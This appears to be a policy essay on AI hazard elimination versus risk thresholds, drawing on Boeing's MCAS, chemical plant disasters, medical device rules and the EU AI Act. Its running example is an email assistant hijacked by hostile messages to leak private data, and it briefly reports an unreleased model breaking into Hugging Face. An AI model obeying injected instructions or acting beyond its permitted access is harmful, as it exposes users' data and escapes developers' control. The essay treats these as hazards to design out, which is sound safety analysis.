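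In the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test, the designers predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because their model left out the contribution of one form of lithium. A safety report for a particle accelerator at Brookhaven put the yearly risk of creating a planet-destroying form of matter at less than 2 in a billion. After the accelerator had been running for five years, two researchers noticed that the report's argument treated the Earth's survival as evidence of safety, even though nobody would be around to observe the alternative. Their corrected estimate was lower still, so a flawed analysis does not always mean a dangerous machine. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) quotes a physicist who put the chance of a black-hole disaster at a later accelerator below 1 in 10<sup>40</sup>, which is far smaller than the chance that the estimate is wrong.

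The correction is sometimes small. In the email example, a complete failure of the classifier would let through only the hostile messages, which are 1 in 100,000. A 1 in 1,000 chance of such a failure raises the risk per message by about a tenth, so the assistant still passes. It would miss the limit only if the chance of failure reached about 1 in 10. Ord and colleagues similarly argue that their adjustment matters mainly when the estimated probability is very low and the stakes are very high. It matters more for a one in a million chance of a billion deaths than for the same chance of a house fire.

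Doubt about an analysis pushes up an estimate like 1 in a billion, because nearly every other value is higher. This is true even if an error could just as easily have made the estimate too high. No analysis can prove its own soundness, but that doesn't have to make every activity look unacceptable, because a second, independent analysis reduces the doubt. If two arguments each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed and share no assumptions, the chance that both are flawed is 1 in a million. Arguments that share no assumptions are hard to find, especially when the same company makes both.

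### How many clean trials a number needs

A developer could avoid some of this by counting failures instead of arguing about them. If each message carries a risk p and the messages are independent, the chance of n messages without a theft is (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. To be 95% confident that the risk is below p, a tester needs a run so long that a system with a risk of exactly p would get through it cleanly only 5% of the time:

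> (1 − p)<sup>n</sup> = 0.05, which gives n ≈ 3/p

Statisticians call this the rule of three. To support a limit of 1 in a million, the tester needs about 3 million trials without a theft. If one theft occurs, the tester needs about 4.7 million trials in total.

The email assistant processes 3 million messages in about seven hours, so the test is practical for this product as long as someone would notice a theft. The test is also harsh, because the assistant would have a 26% chance of causing at least one theft during the run even though its rate of one theft per 10 million messages is well within the limit.

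Testers can save effort by sending only hostile messages. At the invented rate of 1 hostile message in 100,000, the classifier can miss up to 10% of them and still meet the limit. Blocking 29 attacks in a row is enough to show with 95% confidence that its miss rate is no higher than 10%. This cuts the number of trials from 3 million to 29, but it assumes that the share of hostile messages is known and that the 29 attacks are typical of what thieves will send. The second assumption will fail because thieves will stop sending the messages that get blocked.

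It would take about 30,000 years without a given type of AI catastrophe to show from the record alone, with 95% confidence, that its risk is below 1 in 10,000 a year. An estimate below such a limit therefore has to rest mostly on an argument, which may be flawed.

### A mistaken belief that the hazard is gone

Defenders of thresholds can use the same formula against elimination. Ord and colleagues point out that a report calling a catastrophe impossible has shown only that P(X|A) = 0, so the catastrophe can still happen if the analysis is wrong. With the same invented error figures, an "eliminated" hazard carries a risk of 1 in 100,000, compared with about 1 in 91,000 for the guarded one. On these figures alone, removing the hazard would gain almost nothing.

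So the advantage of elimination has to come from a smaller chance of error, not from a risk of zero, and there are reasons to expect that error is less likely. Bloomfield and Rushby compare two arguments that a civil nuclear reactor will not explode like a bomb. In one, the core does not contain enough fissile material (the kind that can sustain a chain reaction). In the other, the core contains enough, but engineers calculate that a meltdown is very unlikely to bring it together in a way that would cause an explosion. Bloomfield and Rushby consider the first argument much stronger because it relies on the design and not on a probability.

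The argument for removing a hazard is also shorter than the argument for a safeguard. Ord and colleagues count about 30 steps in the Brookhaven analysis and note that a 1 in 10,000 chance of error at each step adds up to about 0.3%. Suppose the argument for the safeguard has 30 such steps, the argument for removal has two, and a mistake in either leads to a 1 in 100 risk. If the safeguard's reported risk is 1 in a million, its true risk is about 1 in 32,000. The risk after removal is 1 in 500,000, which is about 15 times lower. That still exceeds a limit of 1 in a million, but a regulator who accepted the word "eliminated" would not find this out.

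A safeguard can also cause failures. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, describe a 1966 accident at the Fermi demonstration reactor in Michigan. A piece of zirconium that engineers had installed as an extra safety feature broke off and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted. They rank redundancy and protection systems among the least effective and most expensive ways to make a design safe, and substituting a harmless material among the most effective. They base this ranking on Leveson's earlier work and don't test it in the paper, and one reactor accident is only an illustration. They also accept that how much risk to tolerate is partly a moral and political question that engineers cannot settle alone.

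A mistake about elimination can be more damaging than a mistake about a safeguard, though. A developer that believes its email assistant has no way to send data out may see no need for a classifier. If it has overlooked a route, such as a summary page that loads images from outside addresses, all 100 hostile messages a day could succeed. If q is the chance that such a route exists, the expected number of thefts is 100 × q a day, compared with 1 a day for the version with a classifier. Removing the sending function is safer only if q is below 1 in 100. A configuration error left Anthropic's test machines online, which suggests that developers should not simply assume q is that low.

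The case for elimination is stronger here because a tester can check directly for an open connection, and because the developer can keep the classifier in the version that cannot send. Expected thefts then fall to q a day, and elimination is better for any q below 1.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX killed 346 people, 189 on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and 157 on an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. The official inquiries into the aircraft describe how a flight-control function came to depend on one sensor under rules that set numeric limits.

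Boeing had mounted the aircraft's new engines further forward and higher, which changed how it handled when the nose was high relative to the oncoming air. According to the US House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report*, the force that pilots felt on the control column during one required test manoeuvre was not as smooth as the FAA demands. Boeing's engineers first considered adding small metal vanes to the wings, but these did not solve the problem. They then added software, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which pushes the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser at the tail. MCAS responded to the angle of attack, the angle between the aircraft and the oncoming air. Each aircraft had two sensors to measure this angle, but MCAS used only one at a time.

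KNKT, the Indonesian accident investigator, found that Boeing had classed an unintended MCAS activation in normal flight as Major under section 25.1309, which limited it to about once in 100,000 flight hours. SCSC, a British association of safety engineers, notes that a single device can usually meet this target, while stricter targets usually require duplicate parts. The classification also meant that Boeing did not have to do two more detailed analyses, which the rules required only for Hazardous and Catastrophic failures. KNKT concluded that a design with two sensors "could have been considered but was not required". Boeing's same assessment rated a similar malfunction as hazardous in an extreme banked turn, according to HeraldNet's *After Lion Air crash Boeing upheld its flight control system*.

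The Major rating depended on Boeing's assumption that pilots would respond correctly within 3 seconds and could counter each activation with the control column alone. KNKT points out that the certification method leaves human error out of the probability calculation, even though manufacturers often rely on the crew to deal with a failure. The estimate therefore left out the weakest protection, a fault Leveson also found in official risk assessments of a military helicopter.

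The House Transportation Committee found a Boeing note from July 2015 that pilots typically took about 4 seconds to react and that a reaction slower than 10 seconds had proved "catastrophic" in testing. Boeing repeated the finding in later versions of the document but never gave it to the FAA. In December 2015 a Boeing employee asked by email whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. The following March, Boeing redesigned MCAS to work at lower speeds and raised the limit on how far it could move the stabiliser from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. The simulator tests behind the hazard rating had not let the stabiliser reach the new limit or covered repeated activations. Boeing told the committee that it had disclosed MCAS to regulators many times over the years.

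On the Lion Air flight, a replacement sensor was misaligned by about 21 degrees, and MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times while the pilots fought it. Boeing had calculated the chance that one sensor would stop working and the other would give a false reading, and found it lower than the "extremely improbable" standard for catastrophes requires. That calculation did not apply to MCAS, which one false reading could activate, so the formula's P(X|A) was tiny but A was false.

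After the first 737 Max crash, the FAA ordered operators to give pilots a procedure for shutting off the stabiliser motor. AIN's *FAA Projected MCAS Could Cause 15 More Max Crashes* (2019) reports an FAA projection that MCAS could cause up to 15 more crashes. The projection assumed pilots would react within 10 seconds. The aircraft kept flying while Boeing worked on the software, until the second crash.

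The return-to-service review by the FAA (2022) describes what Boeing changed. The right-hand column places each change in the military order of precedence.

| Change | Step |
| --- | --- |
| MCAS activates only once each time the angle of attack gets too high | 2, design alteration |
| MCAS cannot move the stabiliser so far that pilots lose control of the aircraft's pitch | 2, design alteration |
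| The software uses both sensors and keeps MCAS off if one gives false data | 3, engineered feature |
| The two flight computers check each other's commands and shut down wrong ones | 3, engineered feature |
| An alert that the two sensors disagree works on every aircraft | 4, warning device |
| Boeing revised or added eight crew procedures and proposed more training | 5, procedures and training |

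None of the changes is at step 1. Boeing kept MCAS because it gives the control column the feel that FAA regulations require, so the aircraft still has software that can push the nose down without a command from the pilot. The FAA did insist that safe flight after a stabiliser failure no longer depend on how quickly the crew carries out an emergency procedure, which moved the main protection up the ranking.

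The case partly supports the argument, because a design with an avoidable weakness met the numeric target that its makers had assigned to it. The aircraft already had a second sensor. Boeing had also built an earlier version of MCAS for the KC-46, a military refuelling tanker, and the House Transportation Committee found that this version used at least two sensors, activated only once and switched off when the pilot pulled back on the stick. After the Lion Air crash, the FAA reviewed the certification of MCAS and, in a draft that it never finished, found gaps in what Boeing had told it but no breach of the rules.

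The better design would still have left the hazard in place, because the tanker also had MCAS. It is unclear whether Boeing could have built a 737 MAX without it. Boeing passed over a stronger safeguard, so the case is evidence that a threshold can let a maker stop too early. That is a weaker claim than saying a threshold approves hazards the maker could have removed.

A defender of thresholds can also argue that the limits were sound and Boeing applied the wrong one. KNKT concluded that if Boeing had rated the failure as more severe than Major, it should have avoided relying on one sensor. A Catastrophic rating would also have triggered the rule against single failures. On this view, the remedy is a better hazard assessment, checked by a regulator.

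That is a good answer to the charge that the limit was too loose, but a weaker defence of relying on limits. A numeric limit applies to a design only after someone classifies the hazard, and here the classification came from Boeing's optimistic view of pilots. An inspector applying a precedence rule would have asked whether a higher-ranked or stronger measure was feasible, and the answer did not depend on how quickly the crew reacted. Boeing might still have resisted. In 2013 its employees worried that presenting MCAS as a new function could mean more certification work and training, the kind of burdens a company cites when it calls an alternative infeasible.

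Under capability thresholds for AI, a developer's classification of a model has similar power because it determines which safeguards the model needs. OpenAI underestimated the unreleased model that broke into Hugging Face, so it did not run its new monitoring on that model. We know about the airliner and this model because something went wrong, so these two cases do not show how often such mistakes happen.

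## How far a duty to eliminate should go

An inspector who rejects a design because a safer one was feasible has to say what "feasible" means. A company can always avoid a product's hazards by not releasing it. An email assistant that is never released can't leak anyone's mail, for example. If not releasing the product counted as a feasible alternative, the precedence rule would reject every product that has any hazard. The rule therefore compares only designs that serve the same purpose, so its strictness depends on how that purpose is worded.

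### A broad purpose and a narrow one

A hazard is removable if at least one design without it can do every task required of the product at a bearable cost. Requiring another task can rule out designs but cannot add any, so a longer list of tasks never makes a hazard easier to remove and may make it impossible to remove. If no tasks are required, releasing nothing qualifies as a design, and every hazard is removable. If the product must do everything that users now do with it, the current product may be almost the only design that qualifies.

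Three ways of describing the purpose of the same AI assistant show the effect:

| Stated purpose | Sending private data to outsiders | Detailed knowledge of pathogens | Skill at finding software flaws |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Help with any lawful request | Not removable, because users want mail sent | Not removable, because biologists ask about it | Not removable, because programmers ask for it |
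| Answer routine office mail | Removable only for replies that need no private data | Removable | Removable |
| Summarise the morning's mail | Removable | Removable | Removable |

The firm deploying a model may be unable to remove a hazard called "removable" in the last two columns. A small firm that sells mail summaries probably rents a large model from another company and cannot retrain it. The company that trained the model could have filtered the training data, but it sells to everybody, so its purpose is the one in the top row, which rules out removal. The small firm can still choose a less capable model, if one exists that summarises mail well enough.

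Whether an alternative is feasible also depends on when the developer considers it. Leaving documents out of the training data is easy before training starts, but doing so afterwards means training the model again. A developer that first considers alternatives in the week of release will correctly find that most are no longer feasible.

The same problem arises with toys in American law. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law Third, Torts: Products Liability* (1998), an influential summary of US case law, discusses a toy gun that fires hard rubber pellets fast enough to injure a child. If its purpose is to be a toy gun, guns that fire soft pellets, ping-pong balls or water are safer alternatives. But if buyers care so much about realism that its purpose is to be a toy gun that fires hard pellets, there is no safer alternative, because the purpose includes the hazard.

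### Who fixes the purpose

Under the EU's AI Act, the developer decides what a system's intended purpose is. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Prohibited AI Practices* reproduces the Act's definition of "intended purpose" as the use that the provider intends, as stated in its instructions, sales material and technical documentation. A provider is whoever develops a system, or has one developed, and markets it under its own name. This is a sensible starting point because the developer knows the product. But a developer that wants to keep a hazardous function can write it into the purpose, as the maker of the hard-pellet gun would like to.

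The EU has limited this freedom for AI systems that count as high-risk because they are safety components of a product such as a lift. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the July 2026 amendment to the AI Act usually called the Digital Omnibus, lets the provider determine whether a system is meant to prevent or reduce danger. But a system also counts as a safety component if its failure would endanger health and safety, whatever the provider intended. A regulator could treat purpose the same way, accepting the developer's description unless the facts contradict it.

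Customers can also provide evidence of what a product is for. Suppose that 50,000 of the email assistant's 200,000 customers want it to send replies, and the other 150,000 only read its summaries. If the developer gives the version that can send mail only to the customers who want it, expected thefts fall from 365 a year to about 91. The product serves a different purpose for each group, so the developer can remove the hazard for the customers who only read summaries without having to choose a single purpose for everyone.

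It seems fairest to allow a general assistant to be offered as a broad product, provided the developer shows, for each function, who needs it and why those people cannot have it separately. Ziosi and colleagues point out that risk management has to cover unintended uses and foreseeable misuse as well as the intended use, and that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems. A developer that lists only the uses it likes will overstate what its customers would lose if a function were removed, since some of the demand comes from people it would not want to serve.

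### Spending without limit on small hazards

Even when its purpose is settled, a duty to eliminate hazards can cost far more than its benefits justify. In the solvent example, the precedence rule required the workshop to spend an extra £5,000 a year on a water bath that lowered the yearly chance of a serious injury by 4 in a million. That is £1.25 billion for each injury prevented, 625 times the value the workshop was supposed to place on preventing one. The same money would prevent far more injuries almost anywhere else in the building.

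If supporters of elimination reply that nobody applies the rule so literally, they concede that something other than the ranking decides when to stop. Setting a risk level below which nobody has to consider removal would turn the rule back into a threshold rule, with a lower threshold. The British test is a better fix because it excuses only those measures whose cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk they remove. It requires this comparison at every level of risk, but the analysis can be shorter for smaller risks, and a paragraph is enough for a hazard that causes bruised knees.

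This objection is weaker for some AI hazards than for solvent trays. Blocking an outside connection on a test machine takes some preparation time, but if the possible harm is a break-in at another company, an engineer can see that the preparation is worthwhile without an accurate probability. The objection is strongest where removing the hazard means retraining a large model to prevent a harm that is both mild and rare.

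### Knowledge that serves attack and defence

The same skill lets a person repair a flaw in a program or exploit it. A model without that skill can't help the people who defend hospitals and power stations, so removing the skill to eliminate the hazard may do more harm than the hazard itself.

Whether removing a skill from a model reduces harm overall depends on who else can supply it. Suppose, with invented figures, that criminals using the model would cause £100 million of damage a year and defenders using it would prevent £60 million. If no other model has the skill, removing it saves £40 million a year. But suppose criminals can get nine-tenths of what they want from other models, while defenders can recover only half of the protection because their employers are slow to approve new software. Removal then prevents £10 million of damage but loses £30 million of protection, a net loss of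 £20 million a year.

Neither set of figures is more natural than the other, and a developer has reasons to prefer the second. The developer can also separate the two groups of users, as in the email example. Offering the skill only to defenders whose identity it has checked preserves much of the £60 million and denies the model to many of the criminals. This is a safeguard, because the model still has the skill and somebody has to check identities well. It ranks below removal in the order of precedence, but it may be the right choice here.

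Biology is an easier case. Filtering has removed specialised knowledge of dangerous biology from small models with little measured loss in other subjects, so most users would not notice the difference. Biologists would lose something useful, but they are few enough that a developer could serve them separately.

### What chemical plants learned about substitution

The idea of removing hazards from a design has its longest record in the chemical industry. In 1974 a cloud of cyclohexane exploded at a plant in Flixborough, England, killing 28 people. In a 1977 lecture, *What You Don't Have, Can't Leak*, Trevor Kletz, a safety adviser at the chemical company ICI, argued that the industry was adding protective equipment to plants when it should have been asking why they held so much dangerous material. His methods were to keep less of a hazardous substance, replace it with a safer one, use it under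 milder conditions, and simplify the plant.

The Bhopal disaster of 1984 became Kletz's main example. A Union Carbide pesticide plant in India released methyl isocyanate, a toxic gas, and killed thousands of people. Several safeguards were out of action that night, including the refrigeration unit meant to keep the storage tank cool. Kletz pointed out that the plant made the substance only as an intermediate step and stored it in bulk because that was convenient. It could have used the substance as fast as it made it, or avoided making it by combining the same raw materials in a different order.

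This is one of the strongest cases for looking at alternatives before safeguards, but Kletz chose it with hindsight, and later writers collected cases where substitution went wrong. Chlorofluorocarbons replaced toxic and flammable refrigerants in the 1930s and turned out to deplete the ozone layer. When makers of metal parts gave up older degreasing solvents, some moved to 1-bromopropane, which doctors later linked to nerve damage in workers. Toxicologists call this regrettable substitution. It happens easily because people know the old hazard well and haven't studied the new one for long.

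Substitution can also move a hazard to somebody else. Hendershot has compared a 90-ton railway tank car of chlorine with one-ton cylinders. The cylinders are safer for people living a couple of miles away because the largest possible leak is much smaller, but the tank car may be safer for the workers, who would otherwise have to connect and disconnect 90 cylinders. A water-treatment works that switches from chlorine to bleach no longer needs the tank car, but some factory still has to make the bleach, usually from chlorine.

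Eliminating one hazard from an AI system can create another or shift the harm elsewhere. A model with less dangerous knowledge may become worse at telling dangerous questions from harmless ones, as Rathi and Radford's document-filtered model did. A company that withdraws a chatbot from teenagers may send them to another chatbot. Developers can address this objection by comparing designs across all their hazards, and for everyone affected, before deciding. That requires risk estimates, but comparing two designs is often easier than estimating the risk of either alone. For example, a factory can tell that water is less flammable than a solvent without knowing the yearly probability of a fire.

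The chemical industry also shows that a duty to consider alternatives is weak if nobody outside the company reads the answers. Contra Costa County in California has required refineries and chemical plants to consider inherently safer systems since the late 1990s, and the city of Richmond adopted a similar ordinance. In August 2012 a corroded pipe at Chevron's Richmond refinery ruptured and caught fire, and about 15,000 people sought medical treatment. The US Chemical Safety Board found that Chevron had repeatedly missed chances to replace the pipe with more resistant steel, and criticised its reviews of inherently safer design as superficial checklists.

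### The less careful competitor

A developer may say that if it removes a function, its customers will go to a rival that guards the same function badly. This can be true, and a calculation can show when. The email assistant's classifier misses 1 in 100 hostile messages, which leads to one theft a day. Suppose the only rival's classifier misses 5 in 100. If the company stops its assistant from sending mail and a share s of its customers move to the rival, those customers will suffer 5 × s thefts a day. Removal therefore increases total thefts among the company's original customers if s is more than one-fifth.

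So the argument depends on a number that the developer should supply. The developer would also have to show that the rival guards the function less well, and it may not know this. Only some companies can make the argument. The rival cannot, since nobody guards the function worse than it does, and neither can a company with no serious rival.

A rule that binds every company in a market removes most of the problem, because customers cannot switch to a company that kept the hazard. It does not help against sellers in other countries or models that anyone can download. Even in those cases, the objection implies only that one company's removal of a hazard would do less good than it appears. If every developer accepted the objection, each would keep a hazard because the others did, which is the weakness Stelling and colleagues saw in measuring risk relative to competitors.

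### "As far as possible" in medical devices

European regulators have already argued over how far to reduce risk when cost is a consideration. ISO 14971 is the international standard for managing the risks of medical devices. In 2012 the European standards bodies reissued it with the same main text and new annexes, which listed seven ways it differed from the EU's directives on medical devices.

The standard mentioned ALARP, which allows manufacturers to consider cost, as a way to decide when they had done enough. But the directives required manufacturers to reduce risks "as far as possible", which according to the annexes left no room for economic considerations. The standard also let manufacturers stop adding measures once the risk was acceptable, whereas the directives required them to apply safe design, protective measures and user information together, and did not let them disregard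 a risk because it was negligible.

If a hospital tube's connector also fits the wrong line, a tired nurse could send a drug into a vein instead of the stomach. A connector that fits only the right line eliminates the hazard. Under ALARP, a manufacturer with good labels and a very low accident rate could weigh the cost of new moulds against the few injuries they would prevent, and might keep the old connector. Under the annexes, that cost did not justify keeping it.

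Taken literally, a duty to reduce risk "as far as possible" never ends, because a manufacturer can always add another alarm. The EU's 2017 Medical Device Regulation defines the phrase as reducing risk as far as possible without adversely affecting the balance of benefit and risk. A pacemaker's casing could always be thicker, but patients wouldn't benefit if it were too thick to implant. The current version of ISO 14971, from 2019, mentions ALARP and the EU's definition among the approaches a manufacturer may adopt.

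The duty therefore stops where going further would reduce the benefit to patients, however much the manufacturer has to spend. This suits AI quite well, because the strongest reason for keeping a hazardous function is usually that it is useful. The rule is less strict than it looks, though, because a manufacturer that spends enough has to raise its price or withdraw the device, and patients then lose the benefit anyway.

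### Article 9(5) of the AI Act

The AI Act has a similar rule for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. The Commission's 2021 draft used the medical directives' phrase, "as far as possible", but the final text is weaker. The European Commission's *Article 9* requires the provider to ensure "elimination or reduction" of risks "in as far as technically feasible" through design and development. For risks that it cannot eliminate, the provider must add mitigation and control measures where appropriate. It must also give users information and, where appropriate, training. It must then judge the residual risk from each hazard, and the overall residual risk, to be acceptable.

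The phrase "technically feasible" does not mention cost, and on that reading Article 9(5) is stricter than ALARP. Other parts of the Article are less strict. It covers only risks that a developer can "reasonably" mitigate or eliminate through design or technical information, and it calls for an appropriate balance in the measures. "Elimination or reduction" is a single step, as in ISO/IEC's guide, so a developer that reduces a risk by design has at least started to comply.

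The main uncertainty is whether a developer may stop as soon as the risk is acceptable. Suppose a system that ranks job applicants marks down anybody with gaps in their employment, which disadvantages people who have been ill. The developer tests it and finds the difference in ranking small enough to call acceptable. It is also technically feasible to remove this route to the harm by deleting the dates from each application and giving the system only the total years of experience. The developer can leave the dates in if an acceptable risk is enough, but must delete them if design has to reduce risk as far as is feasible.

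The second reading fits the wording better. Under Article 9(5), the three kinds of measure "shall be ensured", and a provider that could have eliminated a risk by design but only reduced it has not gone as far as was feasible. But the provider judges what risk is acceptable and defines the system's intended purpose. The European Commission text also requires tests against thresholds chosen in advance to suit that purpose. The law therefore combines a duty to eliminate hazards with an acceptable-risk threshold, and the provider sets most of the terms.

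Nobody will be able to test these readings on a real system for some time, because the July amendments postponed the requirements, in part due to late technical standards. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in the listed sensitive uses, which include hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. A system already on sale by the relevant date is covered only if its design changes significantly afterwards, though systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. This gives developers a reason to launch early and change little, even though hazards are easiest to design out before launch.

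### The injured person's alternative

In much of the United States, courts ask after an accident whether the manufacturer could have chosen a better design. Under the *Restatement*, a product's design is defective if a reasonable alternative would have reduced or avoided the foreseeable risks, and leaving it out made the product not reasonably safe. The injured person normally has to propose the alternative, and the court weighs its cost and its effect on the product's usefulness.

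An injured person's lawyers have a strong incentive to look for alternative designs, which the firm may lack. But if the search is left to them, somebody must be hurt first, and outsiders can rarely see enough of an AI system to show that another design would have worked.

Courts first had to decide whether an AI chatbot is a product. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued Character.AI after her 14-year-old son killed himself. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida refused to dismiss most of her claims. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about its design, such as the lack of age checks, but not for claims about the ideas its characters expressed. The families in this and several similar cases agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury compared designs.

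Florida's courts mainly ask whether a product was as safe as an ordinary consumer would expect. A plaintiff may offer a better design as evidence but does not have to. California, where the parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025 over his suicide, allows either that test or a comparison of a design's risks and benefits. The Raines asked the court to order changes that include automatically ending conversations that turn to methods of self-harm, which would be a cut-off device, the third step in the military ranking. Character.AI has already taken a higher-ranked step by withdrawing open-ended chat for minors, and a lawyer in a later case could cite that as proof that removal was feasible.

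As with the toy gun, the question is whether such a chatbot would still be the same product. A company could say that the product's purpose is companionship, so a companion that will not talk freely is no alternative. A court would then have to decide whether the law should take the purpose of companionship for children as given.

### A use that the EU has banned

Legislators can decide in advance that a purpose does not count. The AI Act has done this since 2 December 2026 for systems that make child sexual abuse material, or realistic intimate images, video or audio of an identifiable person without that person's consent. The ban followed the Grok images of January. Nobody has to estimate how much harm a "nudification" app does, or whether its filters work, because a company may not sell it in the EU for that purpose.

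A system not intended to make such material is illegal only if it meets two conditions. Making the material must be a foreseeable and reproducible outcome that needs no significant technical modification, and the system must lack "reasonable and adequate" safeguards to prevent it reliably and to correct misuse. Safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or "sufficiently reduce" its likelihood. Developers in the European Union may still build image models with the underlying ability. The EU lists data cleaning as one possible measure alongside refusal training, classifiers and usage restrictions, and does not rank them.

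So the law completely bans a narrow tool whose purpose is to cause the harm, but holds a general image generator with the same ability to an unquantified risk threshold. This may be the best a legislature can do with an ability so close to ordinary photo editing. An image model trained without any images of human bodies would be useless to a medical illustrator, and a model that can draw bodies and edit faces can probably combine the two abilities. But a developer that could have cleaned its training data has no duty to try that before adding a filter.

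The ban also tests the claim that customers have nowhere else to go when a rule applies to everyone. UA.News' *EU ban on sexualized deepfakes takes effect* relays a Politico report that nine of the ten most popular undressing websites in the EU were still reachable on the ban's first day, according to the German think tank Agora Digitale Transformation. Austria, Belgium and Croatia had not yet appointed national regulators to enforce the Act, and eleven other countries had only temporary ones.

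The first day of the EU's ban on non-consensual AI-generated nudes is too early to judge its effects. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, and The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reports that the Commission immediately asked Google, Apple and Meta how they keep apps that make these images off their services. Philipp Hacker, a law professor quoted in Entrevue's *Sexual Deepfakes* (2026), expects the ban to make the images harder to create and to make large companies think more about protection. That modest hope is reasonable, since large companies have turnover to lose, though an anonymous website abroad may not.

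### ALARP and AI in nuclear plants

Nuclear operators in Britain have to keep risks as low as reasonably practicable, whether or not they use AI. *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), which the safety consultancy Adelard wrote for the nuclear regulator ONR, explains why AI makes this hard to show. Developers rarely specify fully how a trained model should behave, and nobody can follow its reasoning in detail, so engineers struggle to list its hazards, and testing can cover only some of them. Operators cannot easily show that they have reduced a risk far enough when they cannot describe it.

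Adelard starts with the whole system around the AI, including the people, and then analyses the AI component. The consultancy also leaves models that keep learning while in use out of most of its analysis. Such a model can adapt to slow changes in a plant, but its behaviour changes too, and the operator would have to show that every possible change is safe. Adelard thinks this is likely to be infeasible in most cases, so it assumes that training ends before the model goes into service. An operator that follows this approach removes a hazard by design and gives up a real benefit because nobody could produce the evidence to justify keeping it, rather than because of an estimated probability of harm.

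The choice of task also matters. Many proposed uses are in design and maintenance, where engineers may be able to check the AI's output before anything depends on it. An operator can get part of the benefit from these uses without giving the AI control of a running plant.

ALARP can also favour using AI. One proposed robot would clean up a decommissioned site where a human worker would receive a radiation dose. Rejecting the robot avoids its hazards but leaves the worker exposed to radiation. Not deploying an AI system can therefore leave other hazards in place, and a fair comparison has to include them.

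### A release record

These arguments point to a combined rule that a developer could apply, and an outsider could check, one hazard at a time. The developer first states the purpose and who needs it. It then lists the ways of removing the hazard and gives a reason for refusing each. Four reasons should be enough:

- the design would not serve the stated purpose for the people who need it;
- nobody knows how to build it;
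- it would create more risk overall, including for people who do not use the product;
- its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes.

Being behind schedule is not an accepted reason for refusing to remove a hazard, although delay can count as a cost. The developer may turn to safeguards only after rejecting every removal option, and the remaining risk must then be below a ceiling set by someone else, even if no better design exists.

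The record for the email assistant might look like this, with the same invented figures as before:

| Entry | Hazard: a hostile message makes the assistant send private data to a thief |
| --- | --- |
| Purpose | Answer routine mail for the 50,000 customers who asked for this |
| Removal option: no sending | Adopted for the other 150,000 customers. Refused here because these customers need replies |
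| Removal option: write each reply without access to other mail or files | Refused for now. In a sample of 1,000 replies, 700 needed the calendar or earlier messages |
| Safeguard chosen | Classifier that stops 99% of hostile messages |
| Remaining risk and ceiling | About 1 theft per 500 customers a year, allowing for a 1 in 1,000 chance that the classifier fails completely. The ceiling is 1 in 100 |
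| Review | In six months, or at once if hostile mail doubles or a customer reports a theft |

In the sample, 300 of 1,000 replies needed no private data, so the assistant could write those without access and open the calendar only for the rest. If the two groups attract the same share of hostile mail, this would remove the hazard from nearly a third of the traffic. Under a duty to eliminate, an inspector could refuse the release until the developer has tried this change. Under a threshold rule, the inspector would have approved the assistant without seeing the sample, because its risk was one-fifth of the ceiling.

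The review date matters because the reasons for refusing an option can stop applying. Designs that separate an agent's instructions from the data it reads already reduce performance less in the strongest models than in weaker ones, so an option that ruins a product this year may do little harm to it next year. The record lists each refused option and why it failed, so the next reviewer knows what to check.

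For a model trained from scratch, the developer should open the record before training, while it can still filter the data. Someone outside the product team has to approve the reasons, or the record will end up like the refinery checklists. That could be a regulator, an external auditor or at least a part of the company that is not responsible for the release date. The reviewer needs the authority to reject a reason and the time to look for options the developer left out, but does not need to be able to build the model.

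The record would take a lot of work for a product with hundreds of hazards, so developers should spend most of the effort on the few that could kill people or cause irreversible harm. The line about remaining risk has every weakness of risk estimation, but the lines above it depend much less on that estimate. Even if the estimate is wrong by a factor of 100, the developer will still have removed the hazards it knew how to remove.
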